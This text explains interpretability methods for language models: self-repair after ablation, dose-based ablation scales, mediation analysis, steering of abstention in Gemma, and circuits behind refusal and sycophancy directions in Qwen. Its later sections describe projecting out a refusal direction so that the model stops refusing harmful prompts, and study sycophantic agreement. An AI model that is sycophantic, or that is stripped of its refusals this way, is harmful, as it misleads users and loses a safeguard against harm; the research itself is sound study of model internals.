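Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda recount that certain "name mover" heads normally supply the name, but ablating one causes a "backup" head that normally contributes little to become active and supply the name instead. They suggest thinking of such heads as inputs to an OR gate.

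One early explanation for self-repair was dropout, since a network trained with parts randomly switched off benefits from having backups for them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time by replacing each layer's output with values from other prompts. They then measured how much each remaining layer contributed directly to the score of the token the model had originally favoured.

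"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the favoured token's score, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer normally adds 10 points and later layers make up 7, an ablation shows a loss of only 3.

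McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two mechanisms with the formula y = x + f(x, u), in which x normally equals the input u. When u is 5, x is also 5 unless a researcher ablates it by setting it to 0. With *erasure*, f always equals −x, so y is 0 with or without the ablation. With *self-repair*, f is 0 when x equals u but becomes 5 when x is ablated, so y is 5 either way. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case, even though x normally produces all of it under self-repair. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it does little.

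It is unclear why a model would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour robustness, but they did not test this.

### Ablations as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what researchers have called repair is mostly a component doing what it always does. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score, and a second component responds to it as either a *counterweight* or a *backup*. A counterweight always subtracts 40% of what the first component adds. A backup adds nothing until the first component's contribution falls below 1, and then adds 2.

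| First component supplies | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the counterweight | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Score with the backup | 5 | 2.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The first component supplies 5 points, but removing it lowers the total by only 3 in both cases. The backup makes up the other 2 points after the ablation. The counterweight only seems to repair damage. Its behaviour hasn't changed, because it was already subtracting 2 points and the ablation left it with nothing to subtract. Halving the first component distinguishes the two cases, because the total then falls by 1.5 points with the counterweight and 2.5 with the backup.

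#### The scale

To compare interventions of different sizes, Ahmad and colleagues use paired prompts. Let c be the midpoint between a component's values on the two prompts, and let Δ be its value on the partner prompt minus its value on the original. Setting the component to v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(c − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint between them. For the small model with a wrong opinion, m is normally 5 and is 2 on the partner prompt, so c = 3.5 and Δ = −3.

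| Replacement | Value of m | Dose λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 | 12 |
| Optimal | 4.4 | +0.6 | 10.8 |
| Mean of an even mix | 3.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Paired prompt | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Zero | 0 | about −2.33 | 2 |

All five scores lie on the line y = 9 + 3λ. The model stops agreeing once the dose falls to −1/3, so mean ablation is slightly too weak to stop the agreement. Leaving m alone is a dose of +1, so the strength of a replacement is its distance from +1. That distance is 2 for the paired replacement, which lowers the score by 6 points, and about 3.33 for zero ablation, which lowers it by 10. Steering can be measured on the same scale. With no opinion stated, m has a normal value of 2 and a partner value of 5, so pushing m to 9 gives a dose of about −3.67.

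In real models, the same method gives different doses on different prompts. When a component's values on two paired prompts are close, Δ is small, so even a replacement near the midpoint can be a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation reached a dose of magnitude 5.1 on some pairs.

#### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account by having four chat models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured by how much the right answer's lead shrank when they replaced the core's value with its value on the partner statement.

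They then studied other directions whose weights pointed towards words about truth or falsity. For each one, they set the core to a chosen dose and replaced the direction's value with the one it took on the partner statement, with the core set to the corresponding dose there as well. The amount by which this lowered the right answer's lead is the direction's contribution E at that dose. Within the natural range, from −1 to +1, they describe it by an affine law, which is a straight line that need not pass through zero:

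E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict, and the slope γ is how strongly the direction responds to that signal. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, and Ahmad and colleagues call those with a positive slope "relays".

A neuron in Gemma's layer 38 is an example. For true statements, its own contribution is −0.33 and its slope is −0.73. Normally it contributes −1.06 to the right answer. With the core at dose 0 it contributes −0.33, and at dose −1 it contributes +0.40. These three values lie on the same line, but a researcher who had seen only the first and last would probably say that the neuron had reversed its effect to compensate for the damage.

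Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to results at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at +½ and −½, usually to within about 9% of the direction's total response. This is evidence that the response changes smoothly with dose rather than switching on suddenly, but it doesn't show that the response is linear. A curve through the same three points was more accurate at the new doses, with about a sixth of the line's squared error in standard-error units.

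The weights also provide evidence. Without ablating anything, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely each direction's input weights align with the core's output. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model. We would have less reason to expect this correlation if the response existed only after damage.

The researchers repeated the experiment on the names task in GPT-2 small, where the idea of backup heads began. Of the ten heads they could test, seven followed the law. All of these were counterweights, and they included five of the seven heads known as backup heads. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head already known to suppress the token the model is about to predict. The backup heads' slopes were between −0.02 and −0.13. One head's response was curved, but it became linear when the researchers also fixed the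 suppressing head's value.

#### How much the dose account explains

These experiments make a good case that some apparent self-repair is opposition that existed before the ablation, but they don't show that this explains self-repair in general. The main experiments cover one true-or-false task and one answer token, and the directions came from a list chosen for its vocabulary. The responses also flatten out beyond a dose of −1, where many ordinary ablations land. Even in the names circuit, mean ablation fell outside the natural range for 40% of prompt pairs at one of the two core heads. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in normal use and switch on only after an ablation.

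A counterweight also doesn't fully explain why adding a direction can produce a behaviour that removing it doesn't stop. If a counterweight subtracts 40% of what a component supplies, it will also subtract 40% of what a researcher adds, so it weakens both tests equally. A backup that draws its information from the prompt weakens only the removal test, because on a neutral prompt it has nothing to supply and the added direction has its full effect. When steering succeeds at natural strength but ablation at matching strength fails, a second route or a threshold is a better explanation than a counterweight alone.

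### Telling redundancy from irrelevance

Removing several components together can reveal a second route to the behaviour. In the version of the small model with a threshold of 4, setting m to its no-opinion value leaves a score of 6, and doing the same to d alone leaves a score of 5, so the model agrees both times. Setting both to their no-opinion values lowers the score to 2, and the model no longer agrees. Adding the idle component n to the ablation never changes the result.

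*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by the effect of ablating each one, leaving out three name movers. Eight of the ranked heads were known backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.60, where chance is 0.5. Ranking the heads instead by how much their importance grew after the three name movers were removed raised that probability to 0.94.

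This test finds heads that matter more after an ablation, so it does not distinguish a backup that has just become active from a counterweight whose contribution has risen steadily. Experimenters also need some idea of which components to remove first. Because removing more components does more general damage, the test needs a control that removes the same main components along with a random set of others.

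Graded doses address the first of these problems. A counterweight's contribution changes in proportion to the dose, whereas a backup's stays flat and then jumps. Graded doses also help to identify irrelevant components. The idle component n has the same value on both prompts of every pair, so Δ is 0, there is no dose, and any push takes the component outside its natural range. A flat response is harder to interpret when the component does differ between the prompts, because other components carrying the same signal may already saturate the output.

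Restoration can settle that case. The researcher ablates all the suspected routes so that the behaviour stops, then restores one component to its natural value. In the threshold-4 model, starting from a score of 2, restoring m to 5 gives a score of 5 and the model agrees again. Restoring n to its natural value of 0 has no effect. Restoration differs from steering because it uses natural values, whereas steering n could produce agreement too. A component that fails to restore the behaviour may still be one input to an AND gate, so the researcher should also try restoring components in pairs.

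For the three sycophantic characters, these tests would involve replacing the mode's coordinates with the neutral character's at every token and in every layer from 18 onwards, varying the dose in steps from +1 to −1, and scoring the complete replies on the injection experiment's scale. If the replies stayed sycophantic at −1, the next step would be to find out what else must be removed to change them, and whether restoring the original directions then brings the sycophancy back.

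## What does splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts add?

Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen component, which is the indirect effect. Ablation and steering don't necessarily measure this, because a component can affect the output without responding to the input. In the small model, if m is always 5, zeroing it stops the agreement, and a large enough push on the idle component n produces it. But neither component changes when the user states an opinion, so mediation analysis gives both an indirect effect of zero.

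In the original small model, m does respond to the user. Some of the 10 points that a wrong opinion adds to the score come through m and some bypass it, but because the opinion and m interact, there is more than one way to divide the 10 points.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The same problem arises in medicine. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. A trial that compares women who take the pill with women who don't measures only the sum of a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) studies when researchers can separate the two. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the pill as an example and gives definitions that also work for nonlinear systems.

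Let M(u) be the value the mediator takes when the input is u, and let Y(u, m) be the score when the input is u and a researcher sets the mediator to m. Statisticians call such quantities potential outcomes, because they include results that would occur only under an intervention. In the small model, M(0) = 2 and M(1) = 5. Combining each input with each of these values gives the four scores from the previous section:

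- Y(0, M(0)) = 2, the ordinary run without an opinion
- Y(1, M(1)) = 12, the ordinary run with an opinion
- Y(1, M(0)) = 6, an opinion with the mediator at its no-opinion value
- Y(0, M(1)) = 5, no opinion with the mediator at its opinion value

The effects are differences between these scores.

| Effect | Definition | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 12 − 2 = 10 |
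| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 12 − 6 = 6 |

With a real model, researchers average each difference over many pairs of prompts.

The natural direct effect is the effect the opinion would have if the mediator m kept the value it would have had without the opinion. Pearl contrasts this with the controlled direct effect, for which the researcher chooses the value of m. In the small model, the controlled direct effect is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) = 2 + m, so it is 2 if m is held at 0, 4 if m is held at 2, and 7 if m is held at 5.

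There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding other variables constant can't block a direct path from the input to the output the way holding the mediator m constant blocks the path through m. Pearl's solution was to keep the input fixed and give m the value it would have had under the other input. The resulting change in the output is the pure indirect effect, which Pearl calls the natural indirect effect.

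### Why there are two indirect effects

The pure and total indirect effects both compare m = 5 with m = 2. The pure indirect effect makes this comparison without an opinion, when each unit of m adds 1 to the score, so the effect is 3 points. The total indirect effect makes it with an opinion, when each unit adds 2 because of the interaction term um, so the effect is 6 points.

Only the total indirect effect is guaranteed to add up with the natural direct effect. If we add and subtract Y(1, M(0)), we get

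total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

which is the total indirect effect plus the natural direct effect, or 6 + 4 = 10. The pure indirect effect plus the natural direct effect is only 3 + 4 = 7. The missing 3 points appear only when the opinion is present and m has also responded to it. The epidemiologist VanderWeele treats this remainder as a separate part of the total effect, which gives a three-way split into direct, pure indirect and interactive effects. Here that is 4 + 3 + 3.

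The interaction can be the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment cures the patient, so its total effect is 1. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero does not cure the patient, so the natural direct effect is 0. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Then withholding the drug but giving the aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment does not cure the patient either, so the pure indirect effect is 0.

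If we record only whether the small model agrees, it behaves like this patient, because only the score of 12 is above the threshold. The opinion has to act both through m and around it at once to produce agreement. Its total effect on agreement is 1, while the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both 0. Reporting only those two effects would wrongly suggest that the opinion acts neither through m nor around it. The total indirect effect is 1, because lowering m to its no-opinion value stops the agreement.

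With a threshold of 4, three of the four scores produce agreement. The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect are both 1, and the total indirect effect is 0. The interaction is −1 instead of +1. The two thresholds correspond to the AND and OR gates from the previous section, and the sign of the interaction distinguishes them.

### What ablation and steering measure

Some ablation and steering experiments measure these effects exactly. When the user states an opinion, replacing m with its value from the paired run without an opinion produces Y(1, M(0)), so the fall in the score is the total indirect effect. Copying the value of m from the run with an opinion into the run without one produces Y(0, M(1)), so the rise in the score is the pure indirect effect. Necessity under a paired replacement and sufficiency at natural values are therefore yes-or-no versions of the total and pure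 indirect effects, respectively.

| Experiment on m | Change in score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with paired value, with an opinion | 12 to 6 | Total indirect effect (6) |
| Insert opinion value, with no opinion | 2 to 5 | Pure indirect effect (3) |
| Steer by +7, with no opinion | 2 to 9 | Neither |
| Set to zero, with an opinion | 12 to 2 | Neither |
| Set to the mean of an even mix, with an opinion | 12 to 9 | Half the total indirect effect |

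Steering by +7 measures neither effect because it takes m outside its natural range. Steering by +3 would measure the pure indirect effect because it moves m from 2 to 5. In a real network, the shift needed differs from prompt to prompt, so steering by a constant amount can match the effect only on average.

Zeroing m lowers the score by 10, the same as the total effect of the opinion. This match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the opinion works entirely through m. If m were 3 + 3u instead of 2 + 3u, the total effect would be 11, but zeroing m would lower the score by 12.

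Mean ablation is more clearly related to mediation. If the score is linear in m and m depends only on the opinion, the fall is the total indirect effect multiplied by the share of reference prompts that contain no opinion. The fall is 0.5 × 6 = 3 if half the reference prompts contain an opinion, and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 if one in five does. The same formula gives the average fall under resampling, so both methods understate the total indirect effect by an amount that depends on the reference set.

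### Mediation in language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

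To measure the direct effect, they ran the "man" prompt with a neuron held at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect, they ran the "nurse" prompt with the neuron set to its "man" value. They repeated this for 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

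They studied attention heads with longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and used each head's attention weights as the mediator. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a small set can match the whole model partly because it leaves those heads out.

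Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect. They called this surprising because GPT-2 is highly nonlinear and they had computed the pure indirect effect, which need not add up to the total when combined with the direct effect. Their appendix shows that the two do add up to the total if the mediator has the same effect under both prompts, which means that the pure and total indirect effects are equal. When they measured both indirect effects for every head and example, a fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the two were close on average but could differ on individual examples.

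Additivity is not very informative for a single head that carries very little of the effect, because both of its indirect effects are then close to zero and the direct effect is close to the total, whatever interactions exist elsewhere. The result for all heads together is better evidence, because they carried more than half of the effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, and the parts still roughly added up.

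In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) preferred the total indirect effect to the indirect effect Vig and colleagues had used, because it guarantees that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. They tested whether models understand that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, whereas "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe a joint effort. They swapped one verb phrase for the other, then restored neurons to their original values.

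Ban and colleagues measure effects as log odds ratios and cite a proof that this makes the decomposition exact. The parts would also add up with ordinary differences, as 6 and 4 do in the small model, because the total indirect effect they use ends at the combination of input and mediator where their direct effect begins.

The two indirect effects are equally correct. The total indirect effect is more useful for finding out how much sycophancy would disappear if m stopped responding to opinions, and the pure indirect effect for finding out whether m's response could cause agreement on its own. All four scores come from runs of the same two prompts, so researchers can report both effects and the interaction with little extra work.

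### Two meanings of "direct effect"

In mediation analysis, the direct effect is the part of the input's effect on the output that bypasses the component being studied. Interpretability researchers also use "direct effect" for the part of a component's own effect that reaches the output without passing through later components.

Suppose the interaction in the small model comes from a later component k = um, so that the score is y = 2u + m + k. When the user states an opinion, m and k are both 5 and the score is 12. If we lower m to 2 but hold k at 5, the score falls to 9, so m's direct effect on the output is 3. If we also let k change with m, k falls to 2 and the score falls to 6, so another 3 points pass through k. The opinion's total indirect effect through m is the sum of these, 6. The opinion's own direct effect, which bypasses m, is still 4.

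McGrath and colleagues used direct effects to measure how later layers made up for a missing one. Direct effects suit that purpose because they show what each layer adds to the final score. But ranking components by direct effect will miss those that act early. In the made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace", the head that copies "Nobel" adds nothing directly to the score of "Prize", even though "Nobel" influences the prediction through that head.

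### What is easier in a network than in a patient

These effects are hard to measure in people because Y(1, M(0)) describes a person in two situations at once. Researchers would have to treat a patient while keeping the patient's aspirin intake at the level it would have been without treatment. Pearl notes that they could learn that level only by also observing the same patient untreated. Naimi and colleagues (2014) call such quantities cross-world counterfactuals and point out that estimating them requires assumptions about how outcomes in one world relate to the mediator in the other.

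Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also showed that the most common way to estimate a direct effect, adjusting statistically for the mediator, can give a biased estimate. If the mediator is aspirin use, for example, people who take more aspirin may differ in other ways that affect their recovery.

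Activation patching avoids both problems in a network. It produces Y(1, M(0)) directly, and common causes of the mediator and the output don't bias the estimate, because the researcher sets the mediator instead of observing it.

This makes the effects easy to compute, but the results still depend on the researcher's choice of mediator, input contrast and metric.

#### The mediator

The share of an effect that passes through a mediator tends to grow with the mediator's size. When Vig and colleagues intervened on all neurons at once, the indirect effect equalled the total effect by definition. The same would be true of the complete residual stream at any layer. So if a layer mediates 100% of the effect of a user's opinion, this may mean only that the information has to pass through that layer.

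The shares of several mediators need not add up to 100%. Suppose a later component copies m and the rest of the small model reads only the copy. Then m and its copy each have a total indirect effect of 6, for a sum of 12, although the opinion's total effect is only 10. Adding up the effects of components along one path counts the same effect repeatedly. Parallel components that compensate for each other may each have a total indirect effect of zero.

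A badly chosen direction can also seem to mediate an effect that the model normally carries elsewhere. In the three-neuron network with a dormant path, both indirect effects through the misleading direction v are 3, which is the total effect. The third neuron, which carries the signal in normal use, gives the same results. Researchers can't use mediation analysis to determine which of the two the network uses, so they need independent evidence for their choice of mediator.

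#### The input contrast

An indirect effect depends on which two inputs are compared. If a researcher compares a prompt where the user states a wrong opinion with one where the user states none, the effect will include any general response to the presence of an opinion. Comparing a wrong opinion with a right one removes much of that response and tests something closer to sycophancy. A component that responds only to whether the user states an opinion could have a large indirect effect in the first comparison and none in the second.

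The indirect share also depends on which values of u we compare. As before, let u be 2 for a more insistent user. Comparing u = 2 with u = 1 gives a total effect of 28 − 12 = 16 and a total indirect effect of 28 − 19 = 9, or 56% of the total. The share was 60% when we compared an opinion with none. The difference is small here, but it could be much larger in a network whose components saturate.

#### The metric

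Changing the metric can reverse which indirect effect is larger. On the ordinary scale, the total indirect effect of m is 60% of the total effect and the pure indirect effect is 30%. If the score represents odds and we take logarithms, as Ban and colleagues do, the total effect is log(12/2) = 1.79. The total indirect effect is then log(12/6) = 0.69, or 39% of the total, and the pure indirect effect is log(5/2) = 0.92, or 51%. The interaction also changes from positive to negative, although the model is the same.

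This matters for Vig and colleagues' finding that neurons act "synergistically", because part of the synergy may come from the scale they used. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. The metric is the proportional change in a ratio, and changes in ratios multiply. Two neurons that each multiply the ratio by 10 have separate effects of 9 and a joint effect of 99, even though neither changes what the other does to the ratio.

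The metric also affects which prompts dominate the average. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 129 for professions that people associate with women, compared with 15 for those they associate with men. Vig and colleagues repeated several analyses with three other metrics and found much the same patterns, though the effects were less concentrated in a few components. These results support the findings about where the bias passes through the model more than they support the percentages.

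### Mediation applied to steering

The cause in a mediation analysis can be the strength of steering instead of a change in the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* to study why steering changed how often a model declined to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, factual questions with four numbered answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt told the model to abstain if it saw no clearly correct answer, although every question had one.

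Kumaran and colleagues built a "confidence" vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question, they calculated the margin between the probability of Gemma's most probable answer and the probability of abstaining. The vector was the average activation on 25 questions with a large margin minus the average on 25 with a small margin. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual stream, multiplied it by strengths from −2 to 2, and added it at one layer at a time.

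Steering Gemma's confidence had a large effect on how often it abstained. On 500 new questions, averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. Without steering, it abstained about 28% of the time. Steering towards high confidence also made it slightly less accurate on the questions it answered (53.7% compared with 59.2%).

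The mediation analysis tested two possible explanations. Steering might shift probability from abstaining to the real answers, or it might change how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues called these confidence redistribution and a policy shift, and measured each on every question:

- M₁ is the change, relative to the unsteered run, in the margin between the most probable real answer and abstention.
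- M₂ is the change in the predicted chance of abstaining, given the probability of the best real answer. They obtained it by fitting one curve to the steered runs and another to the unsteered ones.

With X as the steering strength, they then fitted the regressions

M₁ = a₁X and M₂ = a₂X

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ estimate the two indirect effects, and c′ estimates the direct effect. A regression on X alone gives the total effect c.

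| Path from steering to abstention | Estimate | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence redistribution (a₁b₁) | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift (a₂b₂) | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct (c′) | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total (c) | −0.82 | |

Kumaran and colleagues report only the first two shares, the indirect pathways, which they say together account for 93.3% of the total effect. But the direct effect is another 39%, so the three parts add up to −1.09 instead of the total of −0.82. They attribute this to the log-odds scale and argue that the relative contributions remain meaningful. The coefficients come from two different logistic regressions, and adding a predictor to such a regression can change the scale of all the other coefficients. If we divide by the sum of the parts instead, confidence redistribution accounts for about 50% of the effect. In the lecture slides *Mediation analysis*, Vansteelandt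 warns that the traditional regression approach to mediation has no natural extension to nonlinear models.

A more serious problem is that M₁ is almost the outcome itself. Gemma always gave its most probable answer, and the researchers' calibration doesn't change the order of the probabilities. Gemma therefore abstained when abstaining was more probable than every real answer, which means the margin was negative. The steered margin is the unsteered margin plus M₁. Without steering, the best real answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstention had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. Each unit of steering moved the margin by about 0.11, so a push of −2 would lower the margin on a typical question to about −0.10 and make Gemma abstain.

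M₁ was bound to predict abstention well, whatever steering did inside the model. The equivalent in the small model would be to use the score y as the mediator of the opinion's effect on agreement. All of that effect passes through y, but we learn nothing about the mechanism from knowing this.

The policy shift has a similar flaw, because Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from curves fitted to the abstentions it was meant to explain. It also may not represent a change of policy, because the curves use only the probability of the best real answer. If steering raises the probability of abstaining while that of the best answer stays the same, Gemma will abstain more often at the same measured confidence, even though its rule for choosing an answer hasn't changed.

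A common objection to regression on measured mediators is that some other property of the questions might affect both the mediator and the outcome. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this by comparing each question with itself. When they also controlled for difficulty, the share attributed to confidence redistribution was 71.0%. But no such control can make a mediator independent of an outcome calculated from the same probabilities. The researchers also set only the steering strength, and Robins and Greenland showed that setting the treatment alone is not enough to separate direct and indirect effects.

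The steering experiment is still good evidence that the vector controls abstention. It is less clear that the vector represents confidence, because the two groups of questions also differed in how close Gemma was to choosing option 5. A vector that only made the token "5" less likely would also have reduced abstention and raised the margin. Other parts of the study support the link with confidence better. For example, Gemma's confidence when it could not abstain predicted whether it would later abstain on the same question, even after the researchers controlled for difficulty, though this evidence is correlational.

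A stronger test would set an internal mediator instead of measuring an output. Cheng and colleagues did this for refusal by blocking steering's changes to attention values, so the 64-point loss they measured is a total indirect effect with steering as the cause. For abstention, a suitable mediator might come from another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which a linear readout at layer 37 predicted Gemma's confidence on questions without an option to abstain (R² = 0.58). Researchers could steer at layer 31, where the effect on abstention peaked, and hold the coordinate along that readout at its unsteered value. If abstention then stayed near 28%, the effect of steering would depend on a signal that Gemma also carries when it has no option to abstain.

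## What do the three tests say about the same refusal and sycophancy directions?

The tests largely agree for refusal but not for sycophancy. Removing the refusal direction stops most refusals, steering against it does the same, and restoring its coordinate reverses most of the effect of an ablation. Steering against a sycophancy direction makes the model much less sycophantic, but setting the coordinate to its natural non-sycophantic value undoes less than a third of the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic.

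Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran all of these tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their refusal direction is at layer 15. They took one sycophancy direction, the *prompt direction*, from the last prompt token at layer 15, and another, the *response direction*, from layer 20, averaged over the reply tokens. They tested their circuits on questions they had not used to build the directions or find the circuits, usually 64 per test.

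### Circuits before and after a direction

A direction at layer 15 divides the model into earlier components, which determine the coordinate along that direction, and later components, which respond to it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu looked for a circuit in each part. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention blocks and MLPs and whose edges are one node's contributions to another's input. Editing an edge can change what an early MLP sends to one later layer without changing what it sends to the others.

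A *reconstruction circuit* is a set of edges before the direction, which together rebuild the coordinate after a researcher disrupts it. A *transmission circuit* is a set of edges after the direction, which together carry a push along that direction to the output. The model might not use either circuit the same way when nobody intervenes, because the researcher chooses both the disruption and the push.

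Each search compares a "clean" run, which has the effect under study, with a "corrupted" run, which lacks it. (For transmission, the steered run is the clean one.) If s is the quantity that the researchers measure, a circuit C has the scores

F(C) = [s(only C clean) − s(corrupted)] / [s(clean) − s(corrupted)]

N(C) = [s(clean) − s(only C corrupted)] / [s(clean) − s(corrupted)]

F measures keep-only sufficiency, and N measures necessity when the corrupted run supplies the replacement values. Both can exceed 100% if an intervention overshoots. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if F is at least 85%.

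In the small model, the clean run includes a wrong opinion and scores 12, while the corrupted run includes no opinion and scores 2. Keeping only m clean gives a score of 5, so F = 3/10 = 30%. Corrupting only m gives a score of 6, so N = 6/10 = 60%. These are the pure and total indirect effects from the previous section, as shares of the total effect. If s measures only whether the model agrees, F is 0% and N is 100%. A circuit with a low F and a high N therefore matters mainly in combination with something outside it.

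Testing hundreds of thousands of edges one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated their importance with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method takes the difference between what an edge carries in the two runs and multiplies it by the sensitivity of s to that edge, averaged over several points between the runs. In the small model, the sensitivity of s to m rises from 1 to 2 between the runs and averages 1.5, so the estimate for m is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. That is halfway between m's two indirect effects, and the remaining 5.5 points are assigned to the route that bypasses m.

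The researchers then used these estimates to build two kinds of circuit. A top-ranked circuit contains the highest-scoring edges wherever they are, while a connected circuit contains only edges on complete paths from its starting point to its target.

### Restoring the refusal coordinate

For the refusal reconstruction circuit, the researchers produced the corrupted run by projecting out the refusal direction at every layer. The quantity s was the layer-15 coordinate, summed over the prompt tokens. A connected circuit of 699 edges, out of 260,956 candidates, rebuilt the coordinate almost completely (F = 98.84%, N = 93.90%). Both scores are based on this internal coordinate, so they don't measure whether the model refuses.

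To test behaviour, the researchers used a different circuit, the 3,000 top-ranked edges. Qwen refused 95.3% of 64 harmful prompts when only these edges kept their clean values, and 20.3% when the researchers corrupted only these edges. For comparison, projecting out the direction lowered the refusal rate from 93.8% to 6.3%.

They also measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, which are positive when the model favours refusing.

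| Intervention | Mean refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | 4.943 |
| Corrupt a random set of edges (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Project out the direction at layer 15 only | −4.064 |
| Corrupt the 3,000 edges | −9.734 |
| Corrupt the 3,000 edges, restore the layer-15 coordinate | 4.099 |
| Corrupt the 3,000 edges, restore the complete layer-15 state | 4.943 |

Restoring the coordinate recovered 13.833 of the 14.677 points that the ablation had removed, or 94.2% (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%). The last row is a check on the procedure. All the corrupted edges lie before layer 15, so restoring the complete state at every prompt token had to recover everything.

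The experiment's design made it more likely that restoring one number per token would repair so much damage. The corrupted values came from a run without the refusal direction, so the ablation targeted the coordinate that the researchers later restored. Corrupting the edges with values from harmless prompts would have changed many other features as well, and restoring the coordinate might then have recovered less. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu accordingly do not conclude that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

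The 94.2% also doesn't measure the coordinate's share of refusal. Projecting out the coordinate at layer 15 lowers refusal by 9.0 points, and corrupting the edges but restoring the coordinate lowers it by 0.8. These drops add up to 9.8 points, but corrupting the edges alone lowers refusal by 14.7. Either corrupting the edges drove the coordinate below zero, or the rest of the state matters more when the coordinate is low.

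Dividing the model at the refusal direction also made it easier to find a compact circuit for the whole computation. Joining the 699 edges to 10,000 edges found separately after layer 15 gave F = 85.61%. A single search from input to output gave only 71.10% with the same number of edges, and a connected circuit from that search needed 21,605 edges to reach 86.50%. When Qwen wrote full replies, it refused 90.63% of harmful prompts with only the two-part circuit kept, and 51.56% with only the equally large circuit from the single search. But the first part of the two-part circuit passes its complete layer-15 state to the second, so this result does not show that the coordinate is sufficient.

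### What carries a push

The transmission circuits for both traits are compact. To find them, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a method from Cheng and colleagues. Steered and unsteered replies soon diverge, which makes their later words hard to compare, so the researchers ran both versions of the model on the same text and compared their most likely next tokens wherever these differed.

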